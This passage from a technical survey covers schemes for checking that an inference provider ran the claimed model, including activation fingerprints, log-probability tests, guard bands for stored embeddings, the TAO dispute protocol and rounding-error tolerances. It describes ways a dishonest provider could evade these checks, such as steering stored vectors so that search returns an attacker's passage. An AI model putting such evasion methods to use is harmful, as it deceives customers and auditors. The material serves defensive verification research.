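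Sending each activation's position and value would take at least four bytes. TOPLOC halves this with a polynomial. The provider treats each position as an x-coordinate and the 16 bits of the BF16 value as a y-coordinate, then computes the polynomial with 128 coefficients that passes through all 128 points. The arithmetic is modulo a prime below 2¹⁶, so each coefficient fits into two bytes. Positions can be larger than this prime, so the provider first divides them by a number that leaves 128 different remainders, uses the remainders as x-coordinates and sends the divisor along. The fingerprint takes 128 × 2 + 2 = 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token, which is about a thousandth of the size of the full hidden states.

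To see how the verifier reads the fingerprint, suppose the provider's two largest activations are 5 at position 2 and 9 at position 4, and the arithmetic is done modulo the prime 11. The line y = 1 + 2x passes through both points, so the provider sends the coefficients 1 and 2. If the verifier's own largest activations are also at positions 2 and 4, it puts these positions into the formula and recovers 5 and 9. If the verifier has position 5 on its list instead of position 4, it gets 1 + 10 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11 and is unrelated to any activation.

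With the real fingerprint, the verifier replays the text, finds its own 128 largest activations and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. It then compares the recovered values with its own, counting how many positions and exponents fail to match and, where the exponents are equal, measuring how far apart the fraction bits are. Each comparison has its own tolerance. The tolerance on exponents can't be zero, because 1.992 and 2 are neighbouring BF16 numbers with different exponents. *VeriLLM* (2025) also compares exponents first, with thresholds calibrated on differences between an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090.

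In its developers' tests, TOPLOC accepted every honest run across several GPU types, tensor-parallel setups and attention kernels, and rejected every run with a different model, prompt or precision. This limits how high the error rates could be but doesn't prove that they are zero. After 1,000 honest runs without a false rejection, for example, the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

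*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used TOPLOC while training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on answers generated by volunteers' GPUs. Anyone could join, so the team had to check that contributors ran the right weights. The contributors' software computed the fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU kept generating, which lowered throughput by only about 1%. A trusted validator replayed answers to check them. It could check just a random selection, because contributors did not know which answers it would pick and faced a penalty for invalid ones.

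Jaghouar's team says verification is up to 100 times faster than generation. This probably refers to the elapsed time for an answer. Verification saves much less GPU time if prefill has only three to five times the throughput of decode.

### One tolerance for all models

Jaghouar and colleagues write that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models. Karvonen and colleagues disagree, reporting that TOPLOC's single set of tolerances for all models fails to detect minor deviations such as quantization.

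The problem seems to be the tolerance rather than the fingerprint. When Karvonen's team calibrated a separate classifier for each model, it could detect 4-bit weights from TOPLOC's fingerprints within relatively few tokens. A single tolerance for all models has to accept the noisiest honest model, and noise varies greatly between models. The 99th percentile of the team's Token-DiFR scores was 0.61 for an honest run of Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100, but only 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B with an FP8 KV cache, which is a violation. A limit on this percentile that accepts the honest Qwen run would also accept the dishonest Llama run.

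### LOGIC's log-probabilities

A verifier can also compare log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. They contain less detail than a hidden state but more than a single token, and many servers return them on request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, return between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token.

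*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a check of this kind for Inference.net, a network in which anyone can offer a GPU. The provider returns the 20 highest log-probabilities for each token, rounded to the nearest 0.001. After compression, they take 25 to 31 bytes per token, more than three times as much as TOPLOC's fingerprint. The verifier picks ten random positions in the answer and recomputes the log-probabilities there. It keeps the tokens that appear in both lists, then pools the provider's values into one set and its own into another.

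The verifier compares the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between their cumulative distribution curves, which show the share of values below each level. The test converts this gap into a p-value, and the verifier accepts the provider if p is at least 0.95. With 200 values in each set, the gap can be at most about 0.05.

The threshold of 0.95 works here because the two sets contain values for the same tokens at the same positions, so honest sets are nearly identical. The p-value therefore serves as a similarity score, and the threshold is an empirical tolerance. If the two sets were independent samples from the same distribution, as in an ordinary use of this test, p would be roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier would reject about 95% of honest providers.

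Singh tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 10,000 prompts. Honest runs on an H100 and an RTX 4090 both had p-values above 0.999. An FP8 version of the model had a p-value of about 0.15, and a 1-billion-parameter model had one of about 0.006. Singh reports complete separation between honest and dishonest runs, but the FP8 version would have passed at the conventional 5% significance level. Pooling also discards which value belongs to which token, so two models can have similar pooled curves even if they disagree at every position.

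### Activation-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues propose a fingerprint that draws on every activation rather than only the largest. Provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has k rows of D numbers each. D is the length of the hidden state, and k is much smaller. The rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The provider multiplies its hidden state a by this matrix and sends the k resulting numbers. The verifier does the same with its own hidden state â and measures the distance between the two results:

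d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖₂ = ‖P(a − â)‖₂

Each of the k numbers is a weighted sum of all the activations, so a change anywhere in the hidden state can affect the fingerprint. If the provider instead sent the same 32 activations every time, the verifier would miss a change confined to the other activations.

The projected distance reflects the full distance because of a symmetry. The squared length of a − â equals the sum of its squared components along any D perpendicular directions. When the directions are random, none of them is favoured, so each accounts for 1/D of the squared length on average. The fingerprint measures k directions, and therefore

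average of d² = (k/D) · ‖a − â‖²

For a single pair of hidden states, d² varies around this average with a relative standard deviation of about √(2/k), which is 100% for k = 2, 50% for k = 8 and 25% for k = 32. For many vectors, Karvonen and colleagues rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. By this lemma, the k needed to preserve all the distances between the vectors within a given percentage grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors and does not depend on D.

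With k = 32, the provider sends 32 numbers instead of the 4,096 in a Llama-3.1-8B hidden state. It can reduce the data further by sending fingerprints for only some of the tokens. The verifier then averages the distances and compares the average with a tolerance, as with Token-DiFR.

### Tokens and bytes needed

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models the team tested. The values are again AUCs computed only over false positive rates below 1%.

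| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.512 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.571 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.507 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.507 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.506 |

Activation-DiFR needed about 4 tokens to detect 4-bit weights, compared with about 1,000 for Token-DiFR, and 16 tokens to detect an FP8 KV cache, compared with up to 10,000. The two-token figure for 4-bit weights in the paper's abstract again refers to the ordinary AUC. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 4 tokens with k = 8 were enough to detect an FP8 KV cache.

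With such small batches, a verifier can judge each answer separately. Token-DiFR usually needs tokens from many answers, so it can show that something is wrong with a provider but can seldom identify which answer was affected.

To compare bandwidth, Karvonen and colleagues took blocks of 32 tokens and varied both k and the number of tokens with a fingerprint. They then looked for the combination that detected an FP8 KV cache with a given AUC using the fewest bytes per token. The verifier always used an H200. Each cell shows the bytes per token for Activation-DiFR, then for TOPLOC's method.

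| AUC to reach | Llama-3.1-8B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 / 0.219 | 0.156 / 0.312 | 1.438 / 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 / 0.406 | 0.219 / 0.438 | 2 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 / 0.625 | 0.281 / 0.562 | 7.25 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

Activation-DiFR used 43% to 86% fewer bytes in every case. These figures count each projected number as one byte, so a provider who sent 16-bit numbers would need twice as many bytes.

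A mismatch between GPU types affected the amount of data needed much more than the choice of fingerprint did. To reach the highest accuracy, Activation-DiFR needed 30 bytes per token when the provider used an A100, up from 0.375 when it used an H200. Benign noise from the different chip partly hides the effect of the FP8 KV cache, so the verifier has to average over more numbers to detect it. If bandwidth is scarce, buying a GPU of the provider's type may save more of it than using a better fingerprint.

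### Text that fits the model but did not come from it

Activation-DiFR cannot detect a wrong seed because the hidden states are correct for whatever text the provider submits. The wrong-seed column in the table of AUCs therefore stays close to 0.5. The ordinary AUC was about 0.85, but probably because the wrong-seed run used an H200 while the honest pool included A100s. The team warns that its classifiers can pick up such hardware differences.

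A dishonest provider can pass the check by writing the answer with a small model, then running the claimed model over the finished text in a single prefill pass and computing the fingerprint from that pass. The verifier's replay performs the same calculation, so the fingerprints match. TOPLOC, LOGIC and Activation-DiFR all show that the claimed model produces these activations or log-probabilities when given this text, but not that the model's sampler chose the tokens.

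Singh claims that LOGIC resists this kind of attack because it samples positions from the generated answer, and that TOPLOC does not because it validates only the prompt. But TOPLOC's fingerprints covered the hidden states of the generated tokens, at least as Prime Intellect used it. LOGIC would catch the attack only if the provider carelessly reported the small model's own log-probabilities. A provider who recomputed them with the claimed model would pass.

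Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge the gap but consider it less serious, because the provider still has to run the correct model and therefore bears the cost it wanted to avoid. The provider does have to keep the full model in memory, but it can still save some GPU time. Suppose decoding with the claimed model takes 1 unit of GPU time per token, the extra prefill pass through that model takes a quarter of a unit, and decoding with a small model takes another quarter. Cheating then takes half as much GPU time as honest generation. The extra pass would use up more of the saving for a provider who only wants to use 4-bit weights.

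Jaghouar and colleagues added separate checks for this threat. Their validator examines the probabilities that the claimed model gives to the submitted tokens. With proper sampling, most of these probabilities are near 1, with fewer towards 0. If a smaller model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0, because the larger model gives some of the tokens very low probabilities. This check needs no seed, but a small model that closely imitates the large one would produce few such tokens.

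Another check is meant to catch answers that stop too early, which would save a contributor money. An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-sequence token to which the claimed model gives a probability above 0.1. This can also penalise honest contributors, because a correct sampler will occasionally draw an end token with a probability of, say, 5%, and the validator will then reject the answer.

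Token-DiFR closes the gap more directly if the provider shares its seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with Activation-DiFR when the stakes are high.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) makes two other criticisms of TOPLOC. The verifier needs the weights and a large GPU to replay the text, and the fingerprint exposes internal states. The first objection applies to every replay scheme. The second matters less for a verifier that already has the text and the weights, since it can compute the internal states itself. The paper proposes that the provider commit to its activations cryptographically and later open the parts that the verifier selects, which avoids a full replay. A commitment prevents the provider from changing its numbers afterwards, but does not show where they came from, as the paper notes.

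### Guard bands for stored embeddings

Some systems store activations as their final output. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a vector. A search system then finds the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as a question's vector, and a language model answers from those passages. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies small offline devices that receive texts with precomputed vectors, because computing them on the device is slow. Here the provider supplies the vectors, and the verifier is the device or an auditor. The verifier can recompute a vector from its text, but the result will rarely match the supplied one in every bit.

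Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much vectors from the embedding models MiniLM and BGE-M3 change between honest runs. The table gives the largest change in any single coordinate.

| What changed | Setup | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | PyTorch, FP32, GPU or CPU | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | PyTorch, FP16, GPU | about 10⁻⁴ |
| Processor (x86 or ARM) | ONNX Runtime, FP32, MiniLM | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
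| NVIDIA GPU or x86 CPU | MiniLM | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| NVIDIA GPU or x86 CPU | BGE-M3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Apple M2's GPU or CPU | MiniLM | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Apple M2's GPU or CPU | BGE-M3 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Other texts in the batch | ONNX Runtime, dynamic INT8 | up to 0.03 |

The difference in the last row is large relative to MiniLM's coordinates, which are typically only about 0.05 because its vectors have length 1 and 384 coordinates. Dynamic INT8 quantization chooses the rounding scale while the program runs. If all the texts in a batch share one scale, a single text with large activations makes the rounding coarser for the rest. The content of the other texts can therefore affect the result, whereas in Cankaya's experiments with language models, only the number of other requests mattered.

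The obvious check accepts a vector if its angle to the recomputed one is within a set limit. Honest noise moves a vector in no particular direction, but a dishonest provider can use the whole allowed angle to turn a passage's vector towards a chosen question. The wrong passage then ranks first if the allowed angle exceeds the question's margin, which is its angle to the best competing passage minus its angle to the right one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis computed these margins for reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset that the search system answers correctly with honest vectors.

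| Tolerance set to accept | Allowed angle | Questions open to attack, BGE-M3 | Questions open to attack, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 noise between x86 and ARM | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| A cosine of at least 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 99.9% of honest INT8 vectors (MiniLM) | 25.3° | 100% | 98.4% |

Most vector databases store compressed vectors, which makes a tolerance on angles even less useful. In 8-bit scalar quantization, for example, the database divides each coordinate's range into 256 cells and stores only the cell's number, called a code. The coarsest formats can turn a vector by tens of degrees, and a tolerance has to allow for that. In one experiment on such a format, all 60 vectors the researchers had tampered with passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the targeted questions.

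Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore compare the codes. The verifier recomputes the vector from the text, converts it into codes and checks that each stored code equals its own. Codes from honest runs can differ only if a coordinate lies so close to the boundary between two cells that rounding noise moves it across. The verifier allows for this with a guard band, a narrow zone on either side of each boundary.

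Suppose a boundary lies at 0.05 and the guard band extends 0.0000003 to each side. If the verifier computes 0.0500001, it accepts the code on either side of the boundary. If it computes 0.0510000, it accepts only its own code. The verifier decides from its own value whether a coordinate is in the guard band, so the provider cannot claim an exception. Finally, the verifier overwrites the stored codes with its own, a step the researchers call canonicalisation.

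Without a guard band, the check accepted about 99% of honest MiniLM vectors and 91% of honest BGE-M3 vectors in the 8-bit format when one side used an NVIDIA GPU and the other a CPU. Each vector has hundreds of codes, and a single mismatch fails the whole vector. Guard bands of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for MiniLM and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for BGE-M3 were enough to accept every honest vector, and the same widths worked on the Apple M2. Coarser formats needed narrower bands or none, because they have fewer boundaries to cross. The check also detected all 60 tampered vectors.

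A dishonest provider could still choose between two codes when a coordinate falls inside the guard band. At the calibrated widths, this put at most 0.16% of questions at risk, and canonicalisation removes the choice. The widths come from samples on three platforms, so an auditor with other hardware or models would have to measure them again.

The method would be harder to apply to a language model's fingerprints. FP32 noise in an embedding is thousands of times smaller than an 8-bit cell, so few coordinates fall in a guard band, but BF16 activations from two honest servers can differ by one or more ULPs in many places. Cells wide enough to make boundary crossings rare would probably also hide much of the effect of an FP8 KV cache. Canonicalisation wouldn't work either, because a verifier can replace a stored vector but not an answer the customer has already read.

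## Error bounds for single operations, and how disputes are settled

The tolerances in the last two sections were set slightly above the scores of honest runs. A verifier can also set a tolerance through rounding-error analysis, which uses the inputs of a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, to calculate how far rounding could move the result. This works even for a GPU that nobody has measured. Yao and colleagues base their system TAO on such limits. TAO treats a model as a graph of PyTorch operators, which are the matrix multiplications, softmaxes and other functions the model's code calls, and gives each operator its own tolerance. The models they tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators.

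### The rounding error of a sum

The analysis starts from one addition. A floating-point unit that rounds to the nearest number returns

fl(x + y) = (x + y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

where u, the unit roundoff, is half the gap between 1 and the next number. In FP32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Adding a third term multiplies the first two by a second factor of this kind, so the computed sum of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is

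(x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + x₃(1 + δ₂)

In a sum of n terms, each term collects at most n − 1 such factors. A product of k factors differs from 1 by at most γₖ = ku/(1 − ku), provided ku is below 1. The computed sum ŝ therefore differs from the exact sum s by at most

|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ₋₁ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

This bound holds for every reduction order, because no term goes through more than n − 1 additions in any of them. A verifier can therefore use it without knowing which kernel the provider ran.

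The worst case requires every rounding error to have its maximum size and to push the sum in the same direction. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, treat the errors as independent random numbers with a mean of zero, which partly cancel. They replace γₖ with

γ̃ₖ(λ) = exp(λ√k·u + ku²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√k·u

where a larger λ gives a wider bound and a higher probability that it holds. Yao and colleagues choose λ = 4, for a probability of at least 99.93%. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), which describes a test suite for machine-written kernels, uses a similar limit of about 4ε√N times the scale of the data.

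The table below gives the two bounds for a sum of 4,096 terms in FP32. The last column is calculated for terms whose absolute values average 1, and so add up to 4,096.

| Bound | Factor | Allowed error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 2.44 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 |
| Probabilistic, λ = 4 | 1.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0625 |

If each term is +1 or −1 at random, the sum is typically around 64 in magnitude. The worst-case bound allows an error of 1.6% of that, and the other bound allows 0.1%. If the terms cancel to leave a sum of 0.5, the worst-case bound is twice as large as the result.

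The 2019 analysis guarantees the 99.93% for a single product of factors. A sum of 4,096 terms contains 4,096 such products, and their failure probabilities add up to more than 1, so the analysis gives no guarantee for the sum. Higham and Mary, in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels* (2020), instead follow the accumulated error of the whole sum and obtain almost the same bound, with a failure probability that doesn't grow with n. The 99.93% is therefore right for one sum. But an operator may have a million output elements, and a 0.07% chance of failure for each could put about 670 of them outside the bound even when the provider is honest. TAO's check fails a provider if a single element is outside. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, a study of how to test GPU kernels, makes λ depend on the number of outputs. For a million outputs and a total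 failure probability of one in a million, λ is 7.7, which widens the tolerance by less than a factor of two.

Rounding errors are also not random. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, found that a bound that assumes independent errors fails for long vectors of non-negative numbers, and derived one without this assumption. The new bound still requires the errors to have a mean of zero, which may not hold when inputs repeat. A single rounding error can also enter a sum many times. In an example from Shi, a program rounds 1 + 3 × 2⁻⁹ to BF16, multiplies 4,096 ones by the result and adds the products. The rounding error of 2⁻⁹ enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total error is exactly 8. An error model that treats these as 4,096 independent errors would allow only 1.42 and reject the correct result every time.

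For ordinary data, the bounds are instead too loose. If the terms have a mean of zero, Higham and Mary's 2020 analysis gives an error, relative to the sum of absolute values, of a moderate constant times u, regardless of the number of terms. In the example above, u times 4,096 is 0.00024, about 1/250 of the probabilistic bound. Products of activations and weights usually have mixed signs, so a verifier should expect errors from an honest run to be far below either bound.

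### Why the bounds stop at one operator

Many operators consist of several steps. Softmax, for example, subtracts the largest input, takes exponentials, adds them up and divides by the total. At each step, TAO multiplies the errors from earlier steps by the result's sensitivity to them, then adds the new rounding error. For exponentials and similar functions, it uses NVIDIA's stated maximum errors. Yao and colleagues wrote such rules for softmax and 35 other common operators, and their software computes the bounds in 64-bit precision while the model runs.

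A verifier could in principle continue this way through the whole network, but worst-case errors multiply with each layer. Suppose each output of a layer is a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, with weights of typical size 0.02. If every input may be wrong by ε, the output may be wrong by 4,096 × 0.02 × ε, or about 82ε. After five such layers, the factor is almost four billion, and nearly any activation would fall within the bound. Real errors have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the same layer would enlarge them by a factor of only about √4,096 × 0.02 = 1.3. Yao and colleagues call bounds for a whole deep network impractical. They use a dispute to find a single operator whose inputs both sides have agreed on, and apply the theoretical bounds only to that operator.

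### Thresholds from measured differences

The search for the operator needs a tolerance that also works in the middle of a network, where the two sides' inputs already differ slightly. To measure this tolerance, Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100. For every operator, input and pair of GPUs, they computed the absolute and relative differences between the two outputs, element by element.

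The number of elements in an output depends on the length of the input, so the team could not set a limit for each element. It recorded percentiles of the differences, from the 1st to the 100th. The limit at each percentile is the largest value found for any input and any pair of GPUs, multiplied by a safety factor of 3. For example, if at least 99% of an operator's elements always agreed to within 2 × 10⁻⁶, its limit at the 99th percentile is 6 × 10⁻⁶. A provider who changes 5% of the elements by 10⁻⁵ exceeds this limit, even if honest runs occasionally contain one element with a larger difference.

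For the two transformers, these empirical thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds. Most differences in Qwen3-8B were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while most theoretical errors were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². BERT-large, an older language model, showed a similar gap. In the image classifier ResNet-152, the differences and the theoretical errors were both around 10⁻⁵. Apart from isolated spikes, the average difference stayed about the same from the first operators to the last, so the thresholds don't have to widen with depth.

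### From commitment to verdict

TAO is optimistic, so a result stands unless somebody challenges it. A coordinator keeps the records and holds both sides' deposits. In the prototype, the coordinator is a program on an Ethereum test network, but a trusted company could do the same job. The procedure uses Merkle trees, which combine many hashes into one short root. Whoever publishes the root can later prove that an item belongs to the tree, but can't change the item.

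1. The model's owner publishes the roots for the weights and for the graph of operators, together with the empirical thresholds.
2. The provider runs the model and posts a hash that fixes the input, output, GPU type, kernel versions and number formats. If nobody objects within a set time, the coordinator releases the payment.
3. A verifier who has rerun the model and found a difference above the thresholds opens a dispute. The coordinator freezes the provider's deposit.
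4. The provider splits the graph into consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each one.
5. The verifier recomputes the slices and names the first whose output exceeds the thresholds. It thereby accepts the earlier slices, and with them the inputs to the disputed one.
6. The two sides repeat the last two steps on the disputed slice until it contains a single operator. Whoever misses a deadline loses.
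7. The verifier compares the provider's output for this operator with its own. If any element differs by more than the theoretical bound, the provider has to prove that its output is within the bound, or lose its deposit. Otherwise, the members of a committee run the operator themselves and vote on whether the output meets the empirical thresholds.

A dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds with two slices per round. The verifier's recomputation took between 0.46 and 1.00 times as much computation as a forward pass. Splitting BERT-large's graph into 12 or more slices reduced the number of rounds from about 11 to 3.

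The comparison in the last step doesn't account for rounding errors in the reference result, so two honestly computed results could differ by up to twice the bound. This is unlikely to matter while real errors are hundreds of times smaller than the bound.

Generating a text takes many forward passes, so the two sides would first have to find the earliest wrong token and then the wrong operator within the pass that produced it. Yao and colleagues describe this extension, but their experiments cover only single passes.

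The required deposit depends on the error rates. Suppose random audits and voluntary challenges together cover 5% of results and miss one violation in a thousand, so a cheating provider has a 4.995% chance of losing its deposit. Cheating is then unprofitable if the penalty exceeds about 20 times the money it saves. If honest providers also lose their deposits in 1% of runs, the required penalty rises to about 25 times the saving, because being honest no longer fully protects a provider from the penalty. If honest and dishonest providers are equally likely to lose a dispute, no penalty deters cheating.

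### Attacks that stay within the tolerance

If a verifier tolerates small errors in thousands of operators, a dishonest provider can make a small change in each one. Yao and colleagues tested whether such changes can add up to a different answer. Their simulated attacker knows the weights, the input and all the tolerances. It computes how a change in each operator's output would affect the gap between the model's top choice and a chosen target, adjusts all the outputs to narrow that gap, and clips the changes to fit the tolerances. It repeats this until the target becomes the top choice or progress stops.

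For each input, the team ranked the possible answers by their distance from the top choice, divided them into fifths and drew one target from each fifth. They attacked 2,500 targets under the theoretical bounds and 1,250 under the empirical thresholds. The ranges in the table show how the success rate varied across the fifths.

| Model | Empirical thresholds | Probabilistic bounds | Worst-case bounds |
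|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

The attacks on the empirical thresholds failed even when the team tripled the thresholds. To measure false positives, the team ran the full procedure on 1,000 honest inputs for each model, and no run led to a dispute. They don't report a false-positive figure for the theoretical bounds.

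The choice of targets makes the 0% for Qwen3-8B look stronger than it is. The model's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so a random token from even the nearest fifth is a poor continuation of the text. The average gap to these targets was about 18 logits. The failed attacks closed 0.77 logits of it under the unwidened thresholds, and about two logits with thresholds three times as wide. But a provider who wants to change the text can target the runner-up, which is often much closer to the top token. Margins that Cooper and colleagues measured in three other models put the runner-up within 0.77 logits at roughly 5% to 13% of positions. If an attacker can also close this gap by 0.77 logits, it could change the token at many of these positions without exceeding an unwidened threshold.

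Yao and colleagues propose an agreed tie-break rule for such cases, such as a hash that selects one of the nearly tied tokens. This would take the choice away from the provider. But the two sides could still disagree on whether a token is close enough to count as nearly tied, and a margin wide enough to cover 0.77 logits would override the model's output at 5% of positions or more.

### Conditions behind these results

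All these experiments ran in FP32, with TF32 and other fast approximations switched off. Most providers serve language models in BF16 or lower precision, where differences between honest runs are much larger. The theoretical bounds also assume that hardware rounds to the nearest representable number, but NVIDIA's tensor cores truncate.

The success rates come from one attack method, which follows gradients and can stop before it finds the best combination of changes, so a better attack might do more. Even the failed attacks under the probabilistic bounds closed up to 40% of Qwen3-8B's gaps on average.

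The thresholds were calibrated on 50 inputs per model. To check that the measurements had settled, Yao and colleagues tracked how much the running median changed at the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles as they added inputs. But the thresholds depend on the largest value over all inputs, and the highest percentiles limit the largest errors. Maxima settle more slowly than medians, so the safety factor of 3 has to cover whatever the sample missed. The honest inputs in the false-positive test came from the same datasets as the calibration inputs. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a new GPU, kernel or library version can produce errors that exceed the thresholds and cause disputes between honest parties, and that somebody then has to recalibrate.

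The committee matters most against a provider who deliberately makes small changes. Swapping the model or secretly quantizing it usually produces errors above the theoretical bound, so a calculation is enough to settle the dispute. A careful provider would keep the errors between the empirical threshold and the theoretical bound, which is 100 to 1,000 times higher in transformers. The outcome then depends on an honest majority of committee members, each with suitable hardware.

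*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers a GPU that trains a model while a protected processor recomputes randomly chosen steps. The paper argues that a fixed tolerance still lets through many small deviations that add up over a long run, so its protocol records every deviation it tolerates in a ledger with a fixed budget. Because the choice of steps is hidden from the GPU, the recorded deviations give a high-probability bound on the total deviation. A verifier of a long generated text could keep a similar ledger, although noise from honest computation would also use up part of the budget.

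Other dispute systems avoid tolerances by requiring identical bits. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) contrasts TAO with Verde, whose kernels fix the order of every operation on all types of GPU. The kernels in *EigenAI* give identical bits only within one GPU architecture, and none of the A100 results in that paper matched those of an H100.

### Fixed tolerances in kernel tests

Programmers who write GPU kernels face the verifier's problem on a smaller scale. They compare a kernel's output o with a reference r, usually computed by PyTorch, and accept it if

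|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol · |r|

for every element, where atol and rtol are an absolute and a relative tolerance. They mostly pick the two numbers by hand. *KernelMutate* (2026) sets both to 10⁻⁴ for FP32 and 10⁻² for FP16 and BF16, and describes them as acceptance policies rather than error bounds. Some choices are much looser. According to Shi, one BF16 test in the kernel library Liger-Kernel has an atol of 10,000. A test in vLLM with both values at 0.5 missed a memory error that corrupted outputs. In the histories of 11 kernel libraries, Shi estimates that programmers loosened tolerances about two and a half times as often as they tightened them.

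No fixed pair of tolerances can be right for all inputs. The error of a sum grows with the absolute values of its terms, but the sum can be close to zero, so the relative error of a correct kernel has no upper limit. Normalisation causes a similar problem, because dividing by a very small number magnifies earlier rounding errors. Correct versions of one RMSNorm kernel needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on inputs with rows close to zero. A verifier who allows 0.125 everywhere accepts errors 20 times larger than necessary on ordinary inputs.

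The reference implementation can also be less accurate than the kernel being tested. For one element of a BF16 gradient, Liger-Kernel returned 0.00146484 and a 64-bit calculation gave 0.00146491, but PyTorch's BF16 version returned 0.0018158. A test against PyTorch would count PyTorch's error as an error in Liger-Kernel.

### Bounds for BF16 and FP8

Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate tolerance for every output element from the actual inputs. The tester writes a reference program and a precision plan, which states where a correct kernel rounds and to which format but does not specify the reduction order. The tool runs the reference in 64-bit precision and follows the possible rounding errors through it, keeping track of errors that several elements share. This prevents the false alarm in the example with 4,096 identical products.

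Lower-precision formats have larger unit roundoffs, 2⁻⁸ for BF16 and 2⁻⁴ for FP8 (E4M3). If a kernel added 4,096 terms entirely in BF16, ku would be 16 and the worst-case formula would not apply. An FP32 accumulator avoids this, but rounding a result of about 64 to BF16 still adds an error of up to 0.25, four times the probabilistic bound of 0.0625 for the FP32 sum. The plan for a split-K kernel that stores its partial sums in BF16 needs to specify this storage format, because the kernel's errors can exceed the limits for an ordinary kernel.

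Tensor cores weaken the bound further. Truncation always makes numbers smaller in size, so the errors don't have a mean of zero and the √n argument fails. For a core that adds b products at once, Shi allows for the worst case:

(n + 2n/b) · 2u · (sum of absolute values), with n/b rounded up

Shi's tests suggested b = 16 for an RTX PRO 6000 and b = 8 for an A100. In the example with 4,096 terms of average size 1, the allowed errors are 2.25 and 2.5, which are 36 and 40 times the probabilistic bound. By a rough estimate, a provider who secretly rounded the weights to FP8 would change such a sum by about 1.7. The change would exceed 2.25 in nearly a fifth of the outputs, so checking every element would still detect the substitution, but the margin is small compared with the margin for FP32 arithmetic that rounds to nearest.

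For stored outputs, numoracle adds a second check that works like the guard bands for embeddings. Suppose the exact result is 20.07 and the kernel's value before the final rounding must lie within 0.005 of it. The nearest BF16 numbers are 20 and 20.125, with a midpoint of 20.0625, so a correct kernel can only store 20.125. If a faulty kernel truncates and stores 20, the second check rejects it. An ordinary bound might accept it, because it allows up to an extra u × 20.07, or 0.078, for the final rounding.

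Shi tested 13 operators from the libraries Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM in BF16, FP16 and FP32, along with 124 versions, each with a fault inserted by a program. The table compares numoracle with three fixed rules, including a formula proposed for AMD's kernel tests.

| Tolerance | Correct runs flagged (Liger-Kernel) | Correct runs flagged (vLLM) | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 0% | 0% | 116 |
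| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 0.2% | 42.3% | 76 |
| AMD formula | 3.3% | 96.9% | 83 |
| PyTorch defaults | 24.0% | 100% | 59 |

Shi also tuned 400 fixed tolerances on correct runs. Each tolerance that flagged no more than 1% of correct Liger-Kernel runs in every group of inputs detected at most 31 of that library's 53 faults, while numoracle detected 50. On unusual inputs, however, numoracle could not certify every correct result and returned "inconclusive" for 3.7% of runs.

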